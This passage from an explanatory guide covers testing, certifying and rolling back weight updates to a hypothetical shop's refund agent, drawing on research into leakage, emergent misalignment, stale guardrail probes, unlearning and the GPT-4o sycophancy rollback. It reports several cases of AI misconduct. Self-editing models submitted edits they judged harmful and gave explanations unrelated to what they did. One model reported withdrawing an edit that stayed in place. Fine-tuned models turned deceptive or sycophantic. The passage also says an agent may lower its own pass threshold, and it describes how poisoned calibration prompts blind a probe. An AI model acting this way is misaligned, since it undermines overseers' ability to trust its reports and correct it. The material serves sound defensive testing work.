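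The reserved check was too small to rank the edits. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result on it, +2.5 (standard error 1.2), but very different gains on the unseen problems. Part of the difference may come from the token limit, which was 4,096 in the check and 16,384 in the final test. An edit that shortens answers can help a lot under a tight limit but hardly at all under a loose one, so the shop should run its checks with the limits it uses for real customers.

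Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, but this depends on the order of the sessions. Every session started from the original weights, and the check compared each edit with the original model, not with the model in use. If session 8 had come first and session 1 last, the accuracy of the model in use would have dropped from 63.8% to 57.8%. Three edits of different quality come in rising order one time in six by chance. Comparing each new edit with the model in use would prevent such a drop, but here it would need a more precise check, because session 2's edit scored higher on the check than session 8's.

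The smaller models show what can happen without a reserved check. The 9B model mostly added random noise to its last layers. It tested the results only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not detect a loss in accuracy. It concluded that its changes were harmful or had no effect, but submitted them anyway. Its accuracy on 200 unseen problems fell from 47.5% to 0%, because every answer was garbled text that ran to the token limit.

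The 4B model did run useful tests. In all 17, the edited model solved none of the problems, while the original solved 40–50%. The 4B model still kept adding edits until it had changed 240 blocks of weights, and withdrew them only at the end. The 2B model never made an edit. Each of these sizes had only one complete session on its own weights, so the results are weak evidence that the ability to self-edit depends on size, but much better evidence that the agent shouldn't decide whether to adopt an edit. The 27B model could have submitted an edit even if it failed the reserved check, so the shop's software should reject such edits automatically.

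### Practice, selection and final tests

A tester can limit the effects of luck by dividing the cases into three sets before the agent begins. The agent uses the practice set to design its edits, and may run it as often as it likes. Scores on the selection set determine which edit, if any, goes forward. The tester then measures that edit once on the final set, and nobody uses the result to choose another.

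| Set | Self-WSP on GSM8K (ordered list) | The 27B model's eight sessions | A possible split for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3,559 questions | 2,700 problems | 500 past conversations |
| Selection | 512 questions | 256 problems | 300 other conversations |
| Final test | 1,319 questions | 490 problems | At least 299 further conversations |

All three sets need both cases the incumbent gets right and cases it gets wrong. The 299 final cases rule out a failure rate of 1% or more only if the agent passes every one.

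Without a selection set, the shop would choose edits by the practice scores that the agent has been trying to raise. Without a final test, it would report the winning edit's selection score, which is too high on average for the reason given above. If the final result is disappointing and the agent tries again, the shop needs new final cases, because the old ones gradually become another selection set if they are reused.

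The sets also must not overlap. Fan and colleagues found that eight of their 490 final problems were reworded practice problems, though removing them didn't change the conclusions. Refund conversations could overlap more, because one late delivery van can produce forty nearly identical complaints. The shop should put all forty in the same set.

The agent must not be able to open the later sets either. In Fan and colleagues' first sessions, nothing stopped the model's code from reading other files on the computer. They checked all 573 pieces of code that the models had run, found none that had opened a held-out problem, and sealed off the files for later sessions. Kundu found that an early version of the sandbox had similarly left a folder containing an original model readable. Neither gap seems to have affected the results, but blocking access beforehand is easier than searching the logs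 for it later.

Finally, the tester should give a simple alternative, such as random edits, the same number of attempts. Random edits show how much search and selection achieve without any insight from the agent. Ling and colleagues applied 352 random edits separately to the original model and compared the results on GSM8K questions with the ordinary variation between runs. Only 24 edits scored above that range, and about 18 (5%) would have done so by chance if all the edits were useless. Further testing showed that at least one edit did help, raising the full GSM8K score to 22.3%. If the refund agent's best edit can't beat the best of as many random ones, the shop has no reason to think the agent understands its weights.

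### What the agent gives as its reason

A model usually explains its edits, and the explanation can sound convincing even when it has nothing to do with why the edit works. For example, the model wrote that the edit behind Self-WSP's 61.0% result was undoing a mistake, because someone had wrongly multiplied certain weights by about −1.98. Undoing that would have meant dividing by −1.98, but the model multiplied by −1.98 again, and correct answers on the two practice batches still rose from 12 and 20 to 78 and 87.

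Other explanations were empty or described weights other than the ones edited. One consisted only of the sentence "The cost of one chair is \$11," which the model had copied from an answer to a practice question about furniture.

The order of the list explained the model's choice of weights more simply than its stated reasons did. When the list was in order, 62% of the model's valid edits went to the layer at the top, but that layer received only 2.9% when the order was random. Between 9% and 28% of the values in its edits were copies of statistics it had just read. A reviewer who relied on the stated reasons would have missed both patterns.

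Larger models can give better reasons, but those reasons still need testing. Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model by filling eight rows of one block of weights with noise, which reduced its accuracy on 200 problems from 58.5% to 0%. The undamaged model had to find and repair the fault. It correctly named the damaged block, but also concluded that the damage was widespread and changed 19 other blocks. The copy's accuracy after the repair was 33.0%.

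Fan and colleagues then tested the parts of the repair separately. Changing only the named block raised accuracy to 55.0%. With only the other 19 changes, the model solved one problem out of 200. The model had therefore identified the right block, but its 19 unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 points. Testing only the whole repair would have shown an improvement without revealing that these changes were harmful.

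The tester can treat the agent's explanation of its edit as a prediction. If the refund agent claims that the edit makes it check deliveries more often, there should be more delivery checks in the log of tool calls. If the number of checks is unchanged and refunds have fallen, the agent may have become less willing to grant refunds.

A report that an agent has withdrawn its edit also needs checking. In one early session, the 27B model decided to withdraw its edit and put the code for this in its last message, which the software didn't run, so the edit stayed in storage. Fan and colleagues noticed and counted the session as a withdrawal, but a team that loaded the stored edit automatically would have adopted a change its own agent had rejected.

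## Checking a weight update for effects outside its purpose

Suppose the refund adapter has passed its final test, which is good evidence that the agent now checks deliveries before it refunds missing parcels. The adapter also changes the weights the agent uses for exchanges, invoices and product questions. Comparing the agent's average accuracy on those tasks before and after the update can miss many changed answers, because new mistakes and new correct answers can cancel out.

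### Negative flips and leakage

The table shows five invented requests. The adapter is meant to change only how the agent handles missing parcels.

| Request | Correct action | Old agent | New agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel never came; carrier recorded a delivery | Pass to a person | Refund | Pass to a person | Intended change |
| Lamp arrived broken | Refund | Refund | Pass to a person | Negative flip and leakage |
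| Shirt is the wrong size; customer wants another | Exchange | Refund | Exchange | Leakage that helps |
| Return requested after the deadline | Decline | Refund | Offer a voucher | Leakage between two wrong answers |
| Customer paid twice | Refund | Refund | Refund | No change |

On the four requests that don't involve missing parcels, the agent gets two right both before and after the update. Its accuracy stays at 50%, but three of the four answers change.

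Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term **negative flip** for a regression on a single case, which the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Negative flips occur even in updates that are clearly better overall. In their tests, Qwen3 scored about four points higher on average than Qwen2.5, but it named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, where Qwen2.5 had correctly named the blue whale. Qwen3 also got a sum about a teacher's weekly classes wrong, giving the answer one gets by counting Monday's classes but not those on the other four weekdays.

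**Leakage** is the share of decisions that change among inputs the update was not meant to affect. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, count every such change, including improvements and switches from one wrong answer to another. Measuring leakage therefore requires only the model's decisions before and after the update, not the correct answers.

One of their medical updates raised accuracy outside medicine by only 1.1 points, but it changed many more answers than that average suggests. The update changed 9.9% of the decisions there, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. This means about 4.4% went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and 2.2% from one wrong answer to another.

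### Declaring the change before training

If the shop limits how many decisions can change overall, it may reject useful updates, because such updates are meant to change some decisions. In one of Usama and Qadir's examples, 8.9% of requests were inside the intended scope, and the update changed the decisions on 23.7% of those. These changes alone were 2.1% of all decisions, so the update would exceed a 2% limit even if it changed nothing outside that scope.

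Their solution is a **declared change envelope**, a description of the inputs that the update may affect. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, the developer writes down which inputs the update is meant to affect. This can be a rule, a description that a fixed model applies, or a score with a cutoff. The developer publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code computed from the text that no longer matches if anyone edits it.
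2. The developer trains the update.
3. The tester runs the old and new models on requests that nobody used to train or choose the update, and sets aside those inside the declared scope.
4. For each remaining request, the tester records whether the two models made different decisions.
5. The tester keeps updating an upper bound on the leakage, and issues a certificate once the bound falls below the agreed limit.

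A developer who wrote the declaration after training could write it to cover whatever had changed and report no leakage. A declaration that covered every request would allow the same report, so a certificate should also state what share of requests the scope includes.

The bound has to account for the tester checking the results repeatedly. In Usama and Qadir's simulations, a tester who recalculated an ordinary confidence bound after every five requests wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the limit.

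One test that avoids this is a running stake like the one ZayxShawn used to compare prompts. Let ε be the highest leakage the shop will accept and q a lower rate that the tester expects. The stake starts at E = 1, and after each request outside the scope the tester updates it:

E ← E × (1 − q) / (1 − ε) if the decision is unchanged, and E ← E × q / ε if it changed.

As before, the tester stops when the stake reaches 20. If an update leaks ε or more, the chance of the stake ever getting that high is at most 5%. With ε = 5% and q = 2%, each unchanged decision multiplies the stake by about 1.03 and each changed one by 0.4. A certificate therefore takes 97 unchanged decisions if there are no changed ones, and each changed decision adds about 30 to that number. Usama and Qadir average the stake over ten values of q, so the tester doesn't have to guess a good one.

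Most of the certificates use a different test, which gives a running upper limit on leakage without requiring a tolerance to be chosen in advance. This test needs 451 requests to certify 2% leakage when nothing changes, compared with 172 for the averaged stake.

### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir applied this to 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. They counted the option letter a model preferred as its decision. They trained LoRA adapters for several narrow purposes. One learned from 2,000 medical questions, another from 2,000 legal questions, and a third learned a company policy of filing science and technology news under "Business".

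| Model | Update | Gain on its purpose (points) | Decisions changed inside the scope | Decisions changed outside | Share of all changes that were inside | Accuracy change outside (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical | 2.2 | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 |
| | Legal | 8.1 | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 |
| | Policy | 82.7 | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical | 1.3 | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 |
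| | Legal | 8.8 | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 |
| | Policy | 83.1 | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 |

Of the decisions that the medical, legal and policy adapters changed, only about 7–36% were inside the declared scope, depending on the run. Very little of this is noise, since under 1% of decisions differed when Usama and Qadir ran an unchanged model twice with the requests grouped differently. Ten fine-tuned models published by others changed 6–14% of decisions, while their net accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points.

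The policy adapter had partly learned to prefer the letter C, because "Business" was always option C in its training data. More than 80% of the decisions it changed outside news moved to C. Shuffling the options during training cut its leakage on Qwen from 21.8% to 7.9%. The refund transcripts could contain a similar shortcut. If nearly every corrected transcript ends with the agent handing the case to a person, the adapter may learn to hand over cases of every kind. The training set therefore needs some conversations that end in a refund and some that end in a refusal.

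### Anchoring the update to the old model

Usama and Qadir prove that an update can change a decision only if the KL divergence between the model's old and new probabilities is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the old probabilities of its two most likely options. If the old model gave 60% to one option and 30% to the next, the divergence must be at least 0.045. Across 256 trained variants, those with a larger average divergence outside the scope almost always had more leakage (a rank correlation of 0.94).

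This suggests training the update to keep that divergence small. Their method, anchoring, minimizes

L<sub>task</sub> + β × (average KL divergence from the old model on other prompts),

where L<sub>task</sub> is the usual training loss and β sets how strongly the old model holds the new one in place. The other prompts need no correct answers, because the old model supplies the target.

With β = 10, leakage on Qwen fell from 9.9% to 1.4% for the medical update and from 21.8% to 1.1% for the policy update. No ordinary adapter could qualify for even a 5% certificate. All six anchored adapters (three purposes on each of two models) qualified after 200 to 1,750 requests, and qualified again when Usama and Qadir retrained them and tested them on new questions. Simpler remedies did worse; scaling the adapter down to a quarter of its strength still left at least 4.4% leakage and lost about half of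 the policy change.

Anchoring can also weaken an update. On a larger set of medical questions, the ordinary Qwen adapter gained 2.8 points, while the anchored versions gained only 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring didn't work on every model, and most tests of anchored Mistral-7B adapters ended without a certificate. It also preserves the old model's mistakes. If the refund agent already mishandles exchanges, anchoring trains the new version to keep mishandling them.

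The anchor prompts should resemble the requests the shop wants to protect. When a small model learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, its answers to 36.3% of unrelated factual questions changed in substance. Anchoring on multiple-choice questions reduced this only to 29.4%, but adding anchors with written answers reduced it to 12.3%. Regrouping the requests, with no other change, altered 5.9% of the answers. The shop would do best to anchor on its own past conversations about topics outside the update's purpose.

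### Where certificates stop working

In the busy shop with 100,000 calls a day, a 5% certificate would still allow several thousand changed decisions. A few of those could be serious, so the certificate can't replace the clean tests for rare harms.

**An average can hide one badly affected group.** Usama and Qadir trained models on 400 deliberately false facts. An anchored version of this update changed only 5.3% of Qwen's decisions outside the update's scope, but about 90% of the model's answers to similarly worded questions about other people and things. Similarly, an update to the refund agent could change few decisions overall but nearly every decision about broken goods. The shop should therefore set separate limits for the groups it cares about most.

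The limit on leakage for a series of updates is the sum of the individual limits, so 20 updates that are each certified to change at most 5% of decisions outside their scope could together change all of them. In a trial of four successive updates, the ordinary versions changed 19.0% of Qwen's decisions outside all the declared scopes and 41.1% of Llama's, while the anchored versions changed 4.3% and 5.8%.

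**Open-ended chat replies vary too much, even without an update, to certify that an update changed only a few of them.** Usama and Qadir gave 2,000 ordinary chat prompts to each unchanged model twice, grouping the requests differently each time. A second model judged that 21.4% of Qwen's replies and 11.4% of Llama's had changed in substance. Tiny rounding differences early in a long reply can change the rest of it. The ordinary updates had a real effect, changing 40–51% of replies, but no version of either model could be certified as changing at most 5% or even 10%. Some of the second model's judgments may also be wrong, since nobody compared them with people's.

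The shop can partly avoid this by comparing actions and ignoring wording. It can give both agents the same partial conversation and record whether each one looks up the delivery, pays, declines or passes the case on. A program can compare these actions as easily as option letters. But many cases can change even when few decisions do. If 2% of decisions differ and a case takes 20 of them, about a third of cases will contain at least one difference, assuming the decisions are independent.

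### Whether anything predicts a regression

Testing an update would take much less work if we could predict which answers it will spoil, but the update's purpose is a poor guide. Usama and Qadir tried to predict changes outside an update's scope from how closely a question matched the update's description or its training data. They scored the predictions with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random changed case above a random unchanged one. These methods scored between 0.42 and 0.58, while random guessing scores 0.5.

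The old model's uncertainty better predicts which decisions an update will change. When the old model was almost tied between two options, the medical and legal updates changed half or more of its decisions, and when it was very sure, they changed almost none. For most updates, a pilot run with a quarter of the training predicted the changes even better, scoring 0.85 to 0.96. A team that has the resources for a pilot can use it to find the decisions most likely to change and write more tests for them.

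These methods predict changes, but it is harder to predict which ones are for the worse. Sheng and Lu tested several signals on updates to four families of open models. On multiple-choice questions, the best signal was the new model's confidence. On one large benchmark, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.85 for questions the old model had answered correctly, but nobody knows which those are among live requests. For all questions, the AUROC was 0.59 to 0.63. For programming, the most useful signals compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the same text. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining signals seldom helped.

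Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one mathematics test, this caught 40% of the negative flips. But the old model also makes mistakes that the new one has fixed, so the gains and losses can cancel out. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail had a clear net gain. It was 1.8 points on a small set of programming tasks, and they had chosen the signal after seeing the results. The shop can use such signals to decide which cases to test first, but they aren't reliable enough to replace the tests.

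### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can have much worse side effects than a wrong answer about exchanges. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). When training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general, the effect is called **emergent misalignment**. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026).

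Later work suggests the effect is less universal but harder to rule out. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports reproducing it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs. It also appeared late in training. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint at which they were no more misaligned than models trained on secure code. Stopping there is an easy precaution, but one of the two consistently affected models still behaved badly even then when given prompts designed to provoke misalignment.

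*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, a result that depended largely on the length of the training responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and realign them. Small details of a training set can therefore change the result of a safety test.

Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, under 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, as in the code it had trained on, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Further training on up to 10,000 good conversations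 also left some misalignment that code-like prompts could trigger. The teaching version of the insecure code, which had seemed harmless in 2025, also made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

Safety tests for the refund adapter should therefore include both plain harmful requests and harmful requests in the format of the refund transcripts, with an order number and a delivery record.

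A single misalignment score can also miss a lot. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and uncritical agreement. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the fraction of the remaining room for bad behaviour that the model has used up. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the 2025 study, but their average score for discrimination was 0.18. Models trained on bad mathematics also passed those questions, with an average score of 0.31 for deception.

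Deception rose in every model, though negligibly in one. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 across all behaviours but scored 0.425 for deception. If a model deceived in 60% of test cases before training, a score of 0.425 would mean it deceived in 77% afterwards.

It's hard to predict how the shop's own model will react, because it isn't clear which models are most at risk. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link with size, and their worst result came from a model with 14 billion. But that model lost general ability, which may have inflated its misalignment score, and they trained each model only once per dataset. The two studies also used mostly different training data.

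The corrected refund transcripts are much less likely to cause this than deliberately insecure code. The riskiest transcripts are probably those in which the agent tells a customer it has checked the delivery without looking it up. The shop can find these automatically before training by comparing what the agent wrote with its log of tool calls.

### Monitors that no longer fit the model

An update can also disable a safety check without changing the check itself. Some operators use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and flags a request as harmful when its score passes a threshold. An update changes the activations, so the old threshold may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones accurately.

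Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on 16 public model updates. They set each threshold so that the probe flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probe. The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in their first set. In a second set of nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. With the same rise, the refund agent's monitor would flag about 15,000 of its 100,000 daily calls instead of 1,000, assuming nearly all the calls are harmless.

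AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, did not reveal the problem, never changing by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons. It depends only on whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but many more harmless prompts cross the threshold. If scores are normally distributed, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%.

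To fix this, the operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold until it again flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons of the first set, this brought false alarms back to within about 4% of the target rate.

The stored prompts need protection, though. With 1,000 of them, the threshold sits just below the ten highest scores. When Shire and Kim replaced ten prompts with harmful ones that scored very high, those became the ten highest scores, and the new threshold was so high that the probe caught under 2% of harmful prompts. The shop should also keep some labelled harmful conversations, because counting false alarms doesn't measure how many harmful requests the monitor misses.

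A steering vector that the shop computed from the old model's activations may need the same treatment, because its direction and strength could both be wrong for the new weights.

### Retesting earlier fixes

An adapter trained on this month's failures may bring back last month's. Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, describe a system that retrains small models from their mistakes in use and tries to prevent this. A candidate has to pass three checks:

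- It scores at least 0.96 on the failures it was trained to fix.
- It gets no more than two cases wrong in a sample that the deployed model handled correctly.
- It also causes no more than two regressions on the test set from the previous checkpoint.

(One passage in the paper rejects a candidate with exactly two regressions, so anyone copying this gate has to decide which rule to use.)

If a candidate fails, the system returns to the previous version. In one test, a model that sorts customer requests improved from 84.9% to 99.3% after retraining. A second round lowered the score to 98.5%, so the system kept the version from the first round. Each round starts from the original model rather than the last update, which makes it easier to trace a fault to a particular dataset.

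Atreja and colleagues expect these checks to make performance rise or hold steady from one round to the next, but the checks don't guarantee it. Each round is allowed to lose two old cases, and the third check goes back only one checkpoint, so a fix from five rounds ago could disappear unnoticed. The limit of two also counts a leaked address the same as a clumsy reply.

Another weakness is that the agent running the process may lower the 0.96 threshold if it decides that training can't fix the remaining failures. The shop should leave such decisions to a person, since self-made weight edits have already shown why an agent shouldn't judge its own updates.

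### A test suite for the refund adapter

Before training, the shop defines the update's scope as conversations in which a customer reports that a parcel never arrived. It then sets the tests and pass marks below and stores them where the agent can't change them.

| Part | Cases | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Missing parcels that the carrier has delivered, lost or still has in transit, and cases with no status | Beats the incumbent on paired cases and meets the shop's failure limit |
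| Neighbouring tasks | Broken goods, wrong items, returns, exchanges, double payments | A separate leakage limit for each group, and a person reads every negative flip |
| General ability | Product questions, invoices, sums, other languages the shop uses | Accuracy holds up, and leakage stays below the declared limit |
| Refusals and honesty | Requests for other people's data, legitimate requests that resemble them, and harmful requests in plain and transcript format | No behaviour is worse than before, with deception counted separately |
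| Long agent tasks | Whole cases in a simulated shop, from the first message to the payment or handover | Correct final action and no violation in the log of tool calls |
| Monitors | Stored harmless conversations and labelled harmful ones | False alarms return to their target after recalibration, and detection is no lower |
| Earlier fixes | Every case added after a past failure, however old | All pass |

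As with a steering vector, the shop should first run the current version twice to see how much its answers vary. Otherwise, a rule that allows only two regressions could reject an adapter that changed nothing.

A large share of the testing effort should go to long tasks. Usama and Qadir's certificates cover single answers, and Pioneer Agent's tests consist of short tasks such as sorting a request or solving one problem, so neither shows what happens when an agent acts on its own earlier steps. The simulated cases should therefore include a carrier's server that stops responding halfway through the task and a customer who changes their story after the lookup.

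If the shop plans to delete the written refund rule once the adapter is in place, it should test the adapter without that rule, because some of the behavior credited to the adapter may come from the rule.

If the adapter fails only on exchanges, the shop can add to the anchor prompts some past exchange conversations that the old agent handled well, then train the adapter again. The retrained adapter is a new candidate, so the shop has to run the whole suite again, with new exchange cases.

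## Restoring earlier weights

Suppose the refund adapter passes its tests and goes live. Weeks later, the shop trains a second adapter, for gift cards, with the refund adapter loaded. A manager then notices that the agent sometimes tells customers it has checked a delivery when the log contains no lookup. The problem began with the refund adapter, so the shop wants to restore the agent's earlier weights.

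| Way back | Result | Does it restore the old numbers? | What the shop must have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reload a checkpoint | The old weights, without any later training | Yes | The complete weight files |
| Unload an adapter | The weights underneath it | Yes, if nobody has altered them or merged the adapter into them | The original weights and a list of the adapters in use |
| Subtract a recorded edit | Weights close to the old ones | Only if the edit was the last change and rounding lost nothing | The edit and its place in the order of changes |
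| Repeat the training without the bad examples | Weights that the bad examples never influenced | No, but it can produce exactly the weights of a run without those examples | An earlier checkpoint and a full record of the training run |
| Train the behaviour away | New weights that act more like the old ones | No | The old model's answers, for comparison |

Unloading the refund adapter is quick, but it leaves the shop with an untested combination. The gift-card adapter was trained with the refund adapter loaded and may work differently without it. The shop can unload both and retrain the gift-card adapter.

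If an engineer has merged the refund adapter into the main weights, subtracting it may not restore them, because computers store weights to limited precision. Suppose the file keeps three significant digits, a weight is 1.00 and the adapter adds 0.004. The file stores the sum, 1.004, as 1.00, so subtracting 0.004 gives 0.996. The shop should therefore keep a copy of the weights from before the merge.

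The right weights can still behave differently if other parts of the system have changed. A tokenizer converts text into numbered tokens, and a different tokenizer can turn the same message into different numbers. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, alters the weights themselves. For each release, the shop should save the weights, the adapters and their order, the tokenizer, the quantization method, the prompt and the serving settings together. A shop that rents its model can go back only if the provider still offers the old version.

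### Why later training gets in the way

In a simple example, a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Each run of refund training moves the weight halfway from its current value to 8, and each run of gift-card training moves it halfway to 2. After one run of gift-card training alone, the weight would be 1, so it should also be 1 after the refund training is removed.

| Step | Refunds first, then gift cards | Gift cards first, then refunds |
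|---|---|---|
| After the first training run | 4 | 1 |
| After the second training run | 3 | 4.5 |
| After subtracting the recorded refund update | 3 − 4 = −1 | 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 |
| After one step of unlearning instead | −2 | 1 |

Subtraction works only when the refund training came last. When it came first, the gift-card training started from a weight of 4 and lowered it by 1, whereas it would have raised a weight of 0 by 1. Subtracting 4 removes the refund training's own change to the weight but not its effect on the gift-card training.

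The last row uses gradient ascent, a simple form of **unlearning**, or training a model to lose particular knowledge or behaviour. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, so the model gets worse at the examples it should forget. Here one step doubles the weight's distance from 8, which gives the right answer for one order of training and −2 for the other. More steps widen the gap between the two models, from 1.5 before unlearning to 3 after one step and 6 after two.

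*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gap grows exponentially in a type of linear model. Gradient ascent on only the data to be forgotten therefore can't make both models match one that was never trained on it. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the data the model should keep.

They found similar differences in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained copies of each model on the same four datasets, varying only the position of the safety data in the order, and then made each copy unlearn its safety refusals. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the safety data had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. The effect on mathematics scores differed by more than 20% depending on the order. A team that doesn't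 know a model's training history therefore can't predict well how unlearning will affect it.

### Repeating the training without the bad data

A developer who wants to keep later training can return to a checkpoint from before the first bad example and repeat the training since then without the bad examples. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that this can remove their influence exactly. During the original run, the software records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. During the repeat, it follows this record but gives each bad example zero weight.

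The result matched a separate run without those examples, bit for bit, on three models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug there could have affected both. The match included the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program uses to set its next steps. Two models with the same weights but different averages will diverge once training resumes, so a checkpoint for further training should include the averages.

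The record takes up little space. For the largest model it was 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint. The computing is much more expensive. If m bad examples are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the share of the run to repeat is, on average, about

m / (m + 1).

On average, removing one example means repeating half the training run, and removing 20 means repeating 95% of it. Removing a random 5% of the largest model's data took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The method also requires the same hardware and software settings, and nobody can reconstruct the training record afterwards. It would suit the shop best if all the bad transcripts came near the end of training.

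### Why unlearning is repair

Further training and unlearning start from the faulty weights and change them until the model passes some tests. This doesn't restore the earlier weights, and whatever caused the fault may still be there. Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair models by training them on good conversations, but code-like prompts still brought out the same broad misalignment as in models nobody had tried to repair.

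Knowledge can return too, even when the new training data doesn't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then trained it on one of two harmless sets of questions, either about other facts on the forgotten authors or about the full names of different authors. The second set was better at bringing back the forgotten names, because its questions had the same wording as the ones the model had unlearned. After unlearning by 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the second set brought names back, while the first set brought back none. Rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning made the names much less likely to return.

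The refund transcripts are all similar in form, so next month's ordinary training could in principle bring back a habit that the shop had trained away. The experiment studied facts rather than habits, so it doesn't show that this will happen, but the possibility is a reason to test after every later update.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests of leading unlearning methods in which retraining produced recovery rates above 88%. Developers can sometimes restore the unlearning. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) saved the weight change that their method had computed and added it again after further training had weakened its effect. This often worked, and it requires much less computing than unlearning from the beginning.

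Quantization can undo unlearning without any training. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which storing the weights in 4 bits recovered up to 83% of what a model had unlearned. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that this happens because of rounding. If the stored values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.5, so quantization erases the change. The shop should test the quantized model that customers will use.

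### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Free users got the old version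 first and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The refund agent would carry the same risk if customers' ratings determined which changes to keep.

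Before release, the combined model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer to try updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

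The prompt change was a useful stopgap because it took effect before the old weights were back in service. A team that does the same has to remove the extra instructions after reloading the old weights, or test those weights with the instructions in place. In its account, OpenAI doesn't describe any test of whether the old behaviour had returned. It mentions that users' saved memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but doesn't say what happened to memories from those few days.

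### Training data from the faulty version

Reloading the refund agent's old weights doesn't remove the memories that the faulty version wrote, so the shop has to trace them as it would after any bad edit to a file. The faulty version's transcripts also remain, and they can cause trouble if the shop trains on them later.

A model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect called **subliminal learning**. In Cloud, Le and colleagues' *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. A "student" trained on the lists then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher was a misaligned model, about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the control models,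 even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. When the training data was correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead of numbers, about 8% of the answers were misaligned.

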